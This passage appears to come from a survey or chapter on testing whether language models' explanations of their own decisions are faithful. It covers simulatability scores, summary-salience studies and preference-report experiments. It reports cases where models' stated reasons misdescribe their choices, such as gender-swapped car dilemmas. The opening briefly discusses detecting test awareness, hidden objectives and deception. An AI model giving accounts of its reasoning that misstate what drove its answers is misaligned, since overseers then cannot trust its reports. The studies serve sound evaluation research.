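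Nobody can check directly whether the model suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld object that these comparisons show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. They point out that checking an NLA's suggestions by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, works well for a rhyme or a fault in the training data but is hardest for hidden objectives and deception, where auditors need it most. They propose listing claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it, and treating the claims about what it does as hypotheses until someone has tested them by changing the state. Even that may not settle whether a model suspects a test, because a model that only recognises the format of an exam question could react in the same way when the prompt becomes more realistic.

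## Predicting a model's other answers from its explanation

Simulatability gain measures how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of a model's answers to other inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model, and needs no access to the internals of the model being explained. Suppose someone changes "horror film" to "ghost story" in the invented review. A reader who knows that the classifier reacts to the word "horror" will correctly expect a different verdict, while one who believes that the dull ending was decisive will wrongly expect "negative" again.

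### Earlier tests and the leaked answer

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had an observer predict the same answer that the explanation was about. An explanation can then help simply by giving the answer away. They estimated that human-written explanations did this for about 85% of common-sense questions and 97% of sentence pairs.

They did not regard leaking as a fault, since good explanations often do it, but they wanted to stop it from dominating the score. They sorted the explanations by whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. If G₁ is the average gain from explanations that leak the answer and G₀ the average gain from the others, then

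leakage-adjusted simulatability = (G₀ + G₁) / 2

Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while 100 do not leak and lower it by 4. The plain average is a gain of 8.6 points, but the adjusted score is only 3. The adjustment made a large difference for one of their models. The observer predicted 94% of that model's labels on sentence pairs when given its explanations, but the adjusted score was −16 points because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer.

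*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that this kind of averaging can still be unreliable when leakage is very frequent. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoided much of the problem by having the observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. The observer sees the original answer from the start, so an explanation that repeats it adds nothing. The paper looked for explanations that are general, meaning they let the observer infer the model's answers to many new inputs, and precise, meaning those inferences are correct. But it measured only how well the observer did with the explanation, and an observer may do well without one.

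Their new inputs could also differ too much from the original. In one case, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not include.

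### Two predictions for each pair of questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed a version with a baseline and closer follow-up questions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The prompt asks for the explanation before the answer in some cases and after it in others, at random.
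2. The researchers choose a second record from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.
3. Another language model, the predictor, reads the first question, the answer and the second question. It predicts how the model under study will answer the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model under study answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

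Taking the second record from the dataset keeps the comparison realistic. An earlier method that changes one feature at a time produced a record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one that is right 70% of the time. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

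NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%. A fall from 70% to 64% gives −20%, which means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The score is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many right predictions the explanations spoilt. In the first example, they may have corrected 9 of every 30 wrong predictions and spoilt none of the right ones, or corrected 15 and spoilt 6. The difference would matter to someone who has to rely on a single explanation, because in the second case it could mislead them.

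### What the explanations of 18 models were worth

The experiment tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used five smaller or cheaper models as predictors. Six of the seven datasets are tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

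The table gives averages over the predictors for ten of the models. The last column is the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 66% | 70% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71% | 81% | 36% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 64% | 70% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 81% | 35% | 6% |
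| GPT-5 nano | 69% | 79% | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 82% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 79% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 81% | 28% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 80% | 28% | 8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped prediction on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Size mattered mainly among small models. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose at every step from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 did as well with 4 billion parameters as with 27 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 34%, more than Opus 4.5, Anthropic's top model at the time. Letting a model reason longer before answering made little difference.

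The subject mattered more. Averaged over all models, the NSG was 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictors worse. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas, although its overall score was 34%.

The benefit of an explanation also depends on how strong the predictor is. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 percentage points, and the two stronger ones, which judged a smaller sample, gained about 5. The stronger ones had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because their normalised gains were also smaller, at 23% to 24% compared with 33% to 36%. Without any explanation, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 79% of the answers correctly, about as many as the weaker predictors did with one. So the explanations probably supplied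 some general knowledge about patients and employees that a better predictor already had.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models of each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

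Models' own explanations were more useful than borrowed ones in all five families. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, an advantage of 4.3 percentage points. The smallest advantage was 1.7 points, for Gemma.

One pair from the staff data shows how this can happen. The first employee is a woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree who has been in a low-paid, entry-level sales job for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet's explanation emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. The second employee is the same except that she has a postgraduate degree and has stayed for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five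 predictors got each model's answer about the second employee right when they read that model's explanation for the first, and wrong when they read the other model's.

But on average, this is a small part of the effect. Borrowed explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain that models' own explanations did. One likely reason is that the predictors were biased toward expecting the answer to change. Without explanations, they expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with only 12% to 20% with explanations. A text that describes the main considerations may correct this bias even if it describes another model's decision.

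The experiment is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. They take the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the explanations only had to do better than one borrowed from another model, which is much easier than doing better than an informed outsider. The other model was explaining its own answer, had not studied the first model, and had only one answer in common with it. An outsider who had seen a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might well have noticed how much weight it gives to time at the company.

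### The same principle with the genders swapped

For each model in the table, at least 5% of explanations left every predictor with the wrong answer. The researchers call such explanations highly misleading. Their main example is a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it kills four pedestrians crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman.

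GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. It explained that four people die either way, but that swerving would mean deliberately steering into a crossing and endangering people outside the car. It added that staying on course is generally better when a car cannot brake, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even if they are crossing illegally.

The second dilemma swaps the genders, putting the four women in the car and the four men on the crossing. Every reason GPT-5.2 had given still applies, so a predictor relying on those reasons would expect the car to continue ahead, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also reversed its choice on this pair, after stating that "not taking active measures to cause direct harm" should take precedence.

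Both models chose the men's deaths twice, once by leaving the car on its course and once by turning it. The stated principle cannot have been the only reason for the first choice unless the answers vary at random, which is less likely because both models made the same reversal. We cannot tell from a single pair how often either model would favour women, or whether it would do so if the groups were different sizes.

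In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and discussed the gender pay gap, but mentioned neither race nor marital status. When the woman was Black and divorced instead, the model predicted that she earned less. Since both features changed, we cannot tell which one mattered. Across the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers infer that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant features, and are not trying to hide a bias.

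"Highly misleading" is a slightly inaccurate name for the whole category. It covers every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it, so some of these explanations may have been useless rather than misleading.

### Objections to testing self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit the explanations that language models give of themselves. They cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* as a study in this area, but exclude simulatability from their discussion in a footnote, saying it is rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility. Their objections mostly concern tests that remove or alter words, so some apply to the simulatability test more than others.

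A language model can give different answers to the same input, which affects the simulatability test because it used only one answer per question. If a model answers a question "yes" six times out of ten, even someone who understands it perfectly will often predict the wrong answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates this effect for two models by asking them the second questions repeatedly. An ideal predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 36% and 35%, so varying answers explain only part of the shortfall.

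A model also gets no credit for admitting uncertainty. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote in its explanation that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because the instructions required a choice. The researchers could have checked this only by asking the same question many times.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that small changes in spacing, punctuation or wording can alter a model's answer, even when a person would see the two inputs as nearly identical. The simulatability test is less vulnerable to this problem because both questions in a pair follow the same template and differ in features that could reasonably matter. Three versions of the instructions also gave similar results for Qwen 3 32B, with an NSG between 26% and 30%. This shows that the average is stable, but an individual answer may still have changed because of the wording around a feature rather than the feature itself, and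 the test would count that change against the explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat the familiar objections to deleting text, that a model may ignore the text and that unnatural inputs can cause unusual behaviour. These objections barely apply to the simulatability test, because it removes nothing. In six of the datasets, the second question describes an existing record, though the staff records are synthetic. The dilemmas are the only data the researchers generated themselves.

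Their most basic objection is that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, because it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. They add that asking for an explanation may change the answer. This second point limits what the test covers, since the prompts always requested an explanation. The first affects what a good score means but not the score itself, which measures only whether the explanation helps a predictor, however the model came to write it.

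### How a wrong account can predict well

An explanation that the toy classifier labels reviews negative when they are about horror films would predict most of its verdicts correctly, because most reviews of horror films contain the word "horror". But the explanation would be wrong about how the classifier works, because its verdicts depend on the word, not the genre.

Using existing records makes this kind of error harder to detect. Suppose a model predicts a high income for anyone who is married but explains its answers by age, and the married people in the data tend to be older. If both features change together in eight of ten pairs and only one changes in the other two, a predictor that relies on age will be right eight times. Changing one feature at a time would reveal the mistake, but some of the altered records would describe implausible people.

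An explanation can also predict a model's answers well because both have a common source, such as views the model learned from people. For example, GPT-5.2 may have learned from its training data that new employees tend to leave, and may use that both to decide and to explain. This could also produce the advantage over borrowed explanations, since different models will have learned slightly different views. Gemma models show the advantage even though they do no separate reasoning before they answer, so a hidden reasoning text can't be its only source, but views learned in training could still account for it.

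The paper describes an NSG of 100% as perfectly faithful. That is true only if faithfulness just means predicting the model's behaviour on the chosen inputs. Such predictions may be enough for a manager who wants to know how a model would judge similar employees. But the researchers caution that their metric cannot provide guarantees about the worst case, which an auditor would need.

A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. If GPT-5.2 had continued ahead in both dilemmas, the reason might have been either the principle or a habit of choosing whichever option comes first.

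### Highlights and prose for the same answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a predictor both highlighted evidence and prose explanations for the same decisions. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions in each pair, and GPT-5 mini predicted the second answer, with and without an explanation of the first. Some questions had no answer in the passage, so GPT-5 mini also had to predict when a model would decline to answer.

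To find the highlights, Hong and Roth altered parts of the passage and measured the effect on the answer. They then inserted the most influential sentence or word into a template stating that the model mainly relied on it. The models also wrote their own explanations, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a short justification after it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

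| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highlighted evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Highlighted sentences helped predict a model's other answers several times as much as justifications written after the answer, but less than step-by-step reasoning. Highlighting single words, as many attribution methods do, did not help.

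When Hong and Roth used Llama's step-by-step reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. In one of their examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning shown to the predictor already included the fact that the passage does not mention such an office, and the predictor correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer. This is close to answer leakage, except that the reasoning reveals the answer to the second question.

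The results for highlights are also hard to interpret. The predictor saw the whole passage both times, so quoting a sentence could only draw attention to it. Adding the most influential word to that sentence roughly halved the gain for two of the models, although it removed no information. Apparently the predictor reacts to an explanation's form as well as its content. When Hong and Roth instead trained small models to imitate the answers, only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped, and the advantage of highlighted sentences did not carry over.

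The ranking may not apply to other tasks either. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user helped predictors more than the models' raw reasoning did, though the reasoning was about five times as long. Those explanations came with a list of the most important factors, which resembles a highlight. Predictors always saw the prose and the list together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

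In both studies, the observers were language models reading text. A person might use a highlighted passage quite differently from a model that receives the same text in a template. Hong and Roth included human observers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), but the explanations were the models' own prose, so the comparison with highlights has not yet been tested with people.

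## What a model keeps when it summarises

A language model that cuts a text from 200 words to 10 must drop almost everything. What it keeps seems to show what it treats as important, so researchers don't have to rely on the model's own account. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*. They also asked the models directly what was important, and the answers often didn't match what the summaries kept.

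### One document at five lengths

The method has four steps:

1. A model summarises each document in up to 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The prompt sets the word limit but does not mention a reader or a purpose.
2. GPT-4o reads these summaries and writes questions that most texts of the same kind answer, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested. The researchers group questions that ask for the same information and keep one from each group.
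3. A small Llama 3.1 model answers each question from the full document and splits its answer into single claims.
4. A fact-checking model decides which of these claims each summary supports.

For one question and one summary,

score = claims in the answer that the summary supports / all claims in the answer

One question about clinical trials is how the researchers selected and divided the participants. The answer below comes from a real diabetes trial, but the "yes" and "no" entries are invented to show the calculation.

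| Claim | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patients had type 2 diabetes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chance decided who joined which group | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The groups took DBPR108, sitagliptin or a placebo | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The trial had 766 patients | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| The groups had 462, 152 and 152 patients | no | no | no | no | no |
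| **Score** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each row of the final table averages the bottom row across all the trials that answer one question. A question that already scores well at 10 words counts as more important to the model than one whose score rises only at 100 words.

### What thirteen models kept

Trienes and colleagues tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024. They chose texts that people rarely summarise, so that the models would have few examples to imitate: 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts averaging almost 11,000 words.

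Even 10-word summaries of the clinical trials kept the study's topic and the condition being treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a type of information occurs in the abstracts doesn't explain this pattern. For example, only 26% of the abstracts mention adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly steadily.

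Each model summarised every document five times at each length. When the researchers ranked the questions by score, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that models apply a highly consistent notion of importance. But summaries made by picking content at random, without regard to importance, reached 0.92, so most of the consistency must come from the texts and the averaging. An answer that a document repeats in several places tends to appear in any summary, and chance differences average out over a hundred documents.

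Comparing individual claims gives better evidence. Between runs of the same model, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on which claims to include was about 0.80 for the clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Different models also made broadly similar choices, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families. Newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o mini.

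### What experts and the models themselves called important

Eighteen experts, including three physicians for the clinical trials, rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for a summary to answer each question. The models rated the same questions on the same scale. The table gives rank correlations for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, except in the first column, which compares the experts with one another, and the third, which uses randomly selected content.

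| Texts | Experts with one another | Summaries with experts | Random content with experts | Model's ratings with experts | Model's ratings with its summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The correlation between summaries and experts averaged only 0.24 across all models and texts, barely above the 0.22 for random content, even though it used the scores at 200 words, which matched the experts best on average.

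On the meetings, Llama's summaries matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other, and three other models did nearly as well, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.58. These results don't fit the claim by Trienes and colleagues that the match was weak for all four kinds of text, including those where the experts agreed with one another. On the clinical trials, though, random content came slightly closer to the physicians' ratings than Llama's summaries did. All these figures are rough, since there were only 10 to 21 questions for each kind of text. Where experts hardly agree, as in astrophysics, no summary could match them all.

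The correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. Trienes and colleagues conclude that introspection does not reveal the priorities a model shows when it summarises.

Some of this gap comes from noise in the models' ratings. The models rated the questions five times in different orders, and the average correlation between a model's own ratings was only 0.45. Even GPT-4o reached only 0.76, and this inconsistency limits how strongly the ratings can correlate with anything else. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' consistencies. For GPT-4o, that gives 0.50 / √(0.76 × 0.98) ≈ 0.58, so a substantial gap remains.

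The two tasks also use different prompts. The rating prompt includes an instruction to imagine being an expert writing for a typical reader in the field, who will see only the summary. The summarising prompt includes none of this, so a model could rate accurately for that reader but write its summary for a different one.

The scoring may also widen the gap, because it penalises questions with long answers. On a five-point scale, the question about significant statistical results scored 2.5 based on the summaries, 4.0 in the models' ratings and 5.0 in the physicians' ratings. A summary that reports the decisive figure and omits nine others would score low on this question even if the model had prioritised the most important result.

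Still, GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' much better than its summaries did, at 0.53 compared with 0.25. A reader would find the ratings sensible and might not notice that the model follows different priorities when it summarises. In the terms used for explanations, the ratings are more plausible than faithful.

Models may do better when they describe their approach in general terms. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo summarise a news article and state which elements the summary should include, such as the key event or quotations. The model then summarised other articles containing the same elements. Human annotators found 81% of the elements in the new summaries when the model had stated its approach before writing the original summary, and 89% when it had stated it afterwards. In a larger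 test of three models, which GPT-4 Turbo scored, the figures ranged from 66% for Llama 3.3 to 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These figures have no baseline, and anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event. The test also covers only what a summary will include, so a model could pass without indicating what it leaves out.

### Summarising one's own possible answers

A model that cannot reliably rate importance in the abstract might still be able to describe how its own answers to a question vary. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report this variation in a single reply, for instance by saying it is 75% sure that the main city of France is Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are possible.

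They first sampled 50 answers to each question. A perfect summary would be as useful as those 50 answers for predicting the model's next answer. To measure how close a summary comes, they took a new answer, blanked out one word and had another model predict it, once with the summary and once with the 50 answers.

One of their examples blanks out the surname of Australia's first prime minister. With the summary, the second model gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28. With the sampled answers, it gives them 0.78 and 0.18. The summary therefore makes Deakin look somewhat more likely than he is in the model's actual answers. The score is

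average of W₁(p(word | summary), p(word | 50 answers))

where W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other. The average covers many words, answers and questions, and lower is better. The table gives scores in thousandths for three of the 20 models.

| Model | Gives only its most likely answer | Summarises the possibilities | Reasons about them first | Summarises 20 of its sampled answers |
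|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

On the whole, asking a model to summarise the possibilities worked no better than having it give one answer and ignore the others. Models trained to reason at length had the same problem, and fine-tuning didn't solve it. For 36% of the questions, Qwen 2.5 72B reasoned and then wrote a summary with several options, even though its sampled answers all agreed.

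A single answer is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. For half of the questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the same answer every time, so one answer is the ideal summary. But almost every model improved when the prompt included a sample of its answers, and Qwen 2.5 72B then did about as well as people who summarised the same material. So the models can summarise a range of answers when shown a sample, but they cannot reliably describe that range beforehand.

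Even a perfect score would show only which answers a model tends to give, not why it gives them. Kirchhof and colleagues say that phrases such as "what the LLM deems possible" are shorthand for the answers the model would give if sampled repeatedly.

### From what a summary keeps to what decided

The models that summarised clinical trials did not have to decide anything about them. Their summaries therefore show how they choose material for a summary, but do not show whether the same material would determine a decision.

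There are good reasons to doubt that step. A summary has to tell its reader what the text is about, so a 10-word summary of a trial names the condition. But the condition does little to help a model decide whether the treatment worked. That decision may depend entirely on statistical significance, which short summaries leave out. Summaries of trials also name the treatment by convention, and a model trained on thousands of them can follow that pattern whatever it would base a decision on. If the prompt asks for a summary for patients, the model may keep the side effects and drop the study design without any change in how it would judge the trial.

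An experiment could test the inference directly. Researchers would give a model a trial report and ask several times whether doctors should adopt the treatment, to see how much the answer varies when the report stays the same. In a fresh session, they would have the same model summarise the report without any mention of the decision. They would then sort the report's claims into those the summary kept and those it dropped. Finally, they would change one claim at a time in the full report, for example by turning 766 patients into 76, and ask for the decision again.

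If changes to the claims the model keeps alter its decision more often than comparable changes to the claims it drops, the summary is some guide to the basis for the decision. If both have the same effect, it is not. Making the changes comparable is hard, since reversing the main result is a much bigger change than adjusting the patients' average age. Repeating the summarising step for different readers would also help. The original decision stays the same, so any differences between the claims kept for a patient and for an investor cannot reflect the basis for that decision.

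No published study appears to have run exactly this experiment, but there is evidence that content a summary might drop can affect a model's decision. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) compares models' decisions with and without extra passages that give no valid reason to change the answer, and finds that such passages can steer a model towards an error. In its example, a model chooses the cheaper of two hotels even though that hotel lacks the free cancellation the task requires. A good summariser would have good reason to leave out such an irrelevant passage, and the summary would then omit something that had influenced the decision.

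The closest test is in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged from each discussion whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. They then judged it again from a bullet-point summary, written by GPT-5.4 mini, that was about 4% as long. The judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the original.

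The researchers split the filings into headline facts, context and boilerplate. Context includes the caveats and comparisons that a reader needs to interpret a headline figure. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Where the judgment had changed, the researchers added some of the omitted facts to the summary and asked again. Adding context restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The gap was smaller for transcripts of earnings calls, at 33% compared with 19% to 27%.

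So in many of these cases, the summary had dropped facts that affected the judgment, and someone using it to infer the basis for the original decision would have missed them. What the summariser kept also depended on its instructions. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 mini to preserve caveats and comparisons, the share of filings with a changed judgment fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. Even recent models do not agree closely on what to keep. Across the four summarisers tested, each pair led to the same judgment for only about three quarters of the documents on average.

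This falls short of the missing experiment in two ways. First, Lee and colleagues added facts to the summaries instead of changing them in the filings, and they did not test the facts that the summaries had kept, which may have mattered even more than the omitted ones. Second, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries that other models used to decide, and a model's own summary might more closely match what it relies on when it decides.

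## Inferring preferences from highlights and stated reasons

Suppose a language model recommends flat A, which has a balcony, over flat B, which doesn't, and the highlight for its decision is "balcony". The model could make this choice and get this highlight whether it counts a balcony for or against a flat, so we can't infer from the choice and the highlight that it prefers flats with balconies.

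Flat A is also €200 a month cheaper and ten minutes' walk closer to the station. Two invented choosers give flat A points for each way it differs from flat B, and choose it if the total is above zero:

| | Balcony | Lower rent | Shorter walk | Total for flat A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chooser | +30 | +20 | +20 | +70 |
| Second chooser | −30 | +20 | +20 | +10 |

The balcony has the largest effect on both totals, so a method that ranks words by the size of their effect will highlight "balcony" for both choosers. A deletion test can tell the choosers apart, because removing the balcony changes both totals to +40, which is a fall for the first chooser and a rise for the second. This shows the direction of the effect on this one decision, but not how much extra rent the first chooser would accept for a balcony or whether it would accept a longer walk to get one.

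To find out, we have to offer it other flats. If two flats are identical except that one has a balcony and costs more, the first chooser will pay €250 more in rent for the balcony but not €350 more. This puts the value of a balcony between €250 and €350. In the same way, it will pay €150 more but not €250 more for a walk that is ten minutes shorter, so it values a balcony more than saving ten minutes of walking.

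Choices of this kind reveal only the ratios between the weights, since doubling every weight would leave every choice unchanged. The attributes also have to vary separately. If every flat with a balcony were on the top floor, the choices would not show whether balconies or height affected the model's decisions.

### Weights planted by training

A language model may weigh many attributes and choose inconsistently, so researchers estimate all the weights together from a large number of choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this approach to test whether models can report their own weights. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat and Thor looking for a refrigerator. Each shopper compares options on five attributes and has five random weights between −100 and +100. If ω_i is the weight of attribute i and o_i is an option's value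 on it, scaled to a common range, the shopper chooses the option with the larger sum

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each shopper. The training examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each shopper, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to them:

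p(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₀ + β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅

Here d_i is the difference between the two options on attribute i, divided by the full range of that attribute, and β_i is the weight the model has learned for it. The constant β₀ accounts for any tendency to pick the first option. Dividing by the range makes each weight depend on how much the available options vary. If all the rents lie between €900 and €950, even a model that is very sensitive to price will have a small weight for rent.

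The learned weights correlated strongly with the planted ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini). The researchers then gave the models more pairs of options and asked them to report, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without revealing the decision. They averaged ten reports per shopper. Each report came from a fresh session, so the models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices.

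The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights that the models' choices revealed.

| Weights and reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reports from the original untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after further training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for 100 new shoppers, before training on reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
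| Weights for 100 new shoppers, after training on reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense about shoppers was almost no help, so the trained models' reports must depend on something the models learned in training. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and any single reported weight may be far off. Some of the unexplained variation comes from error in estimating the weights from 50 choices per shopper.

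To train the models to report their weights, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half the shoppers, then tested them on the other half. They used the planted weights as the correct answers, not the slightly different ones the models had learned, because otherwise a model might have improved only by learning to report its leftover common-sense leanings. After training, the correlations came close to 0.80, the highest that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights.

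Part of the improvement may come from the model learning how to use negative numbers in its reports. The prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute and does not explain what a negative number means. A model that avoids noisy flats might report +80 for noise because noise strongly affects its choices, although those choices imply a negative weight. Examples of correct reports would teach it the convention, and the correlation would rise even if it had learned nothing about its own preferences. Scoring the signs and sizes separately would show how much of the gain came from learning the convention.

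### Planted and acquired preferences

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Training a model to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe his tastes correctly without examining anything inside itself.

In ordinary training, a model's reports and choices have more opportunity to diverge. The model is trained on countless statements by people about what they value, and developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves. It could learn from one set of examples to report that it has no favourites, and from another to favour one kind of option. No text described the planted weights, so the model had no conflicting descriptions of them to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that training on choices alone can make reports fairly accurate, but it doesn't show that they remain accurate when other training has shaped how the model describes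 itself.

The last two rows of the table address this question more directly, because nobody planted those weights. But common sense could explain both the choices and the reports, just as it could explain GPT-5.2's predictions about employees. Comparing GPT-4o's reports with the weights inferred from GPT-4o mini's choices would show how much of the match is specific to GPT-4o.

All these preferences also belong to characters the model plays. One model has 100 sets of preferences and switches between them when the name in the prompt changes, so its preference weights as Macbeth can't be used to predict what it would choose when it isn't playing a character. The method also covers only decisions that a weighted sum describes well. For example, five separate weights can't represent the preference of a buyer who wants a balcony only if the street is quiet.

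### Influences that the explanations leave out

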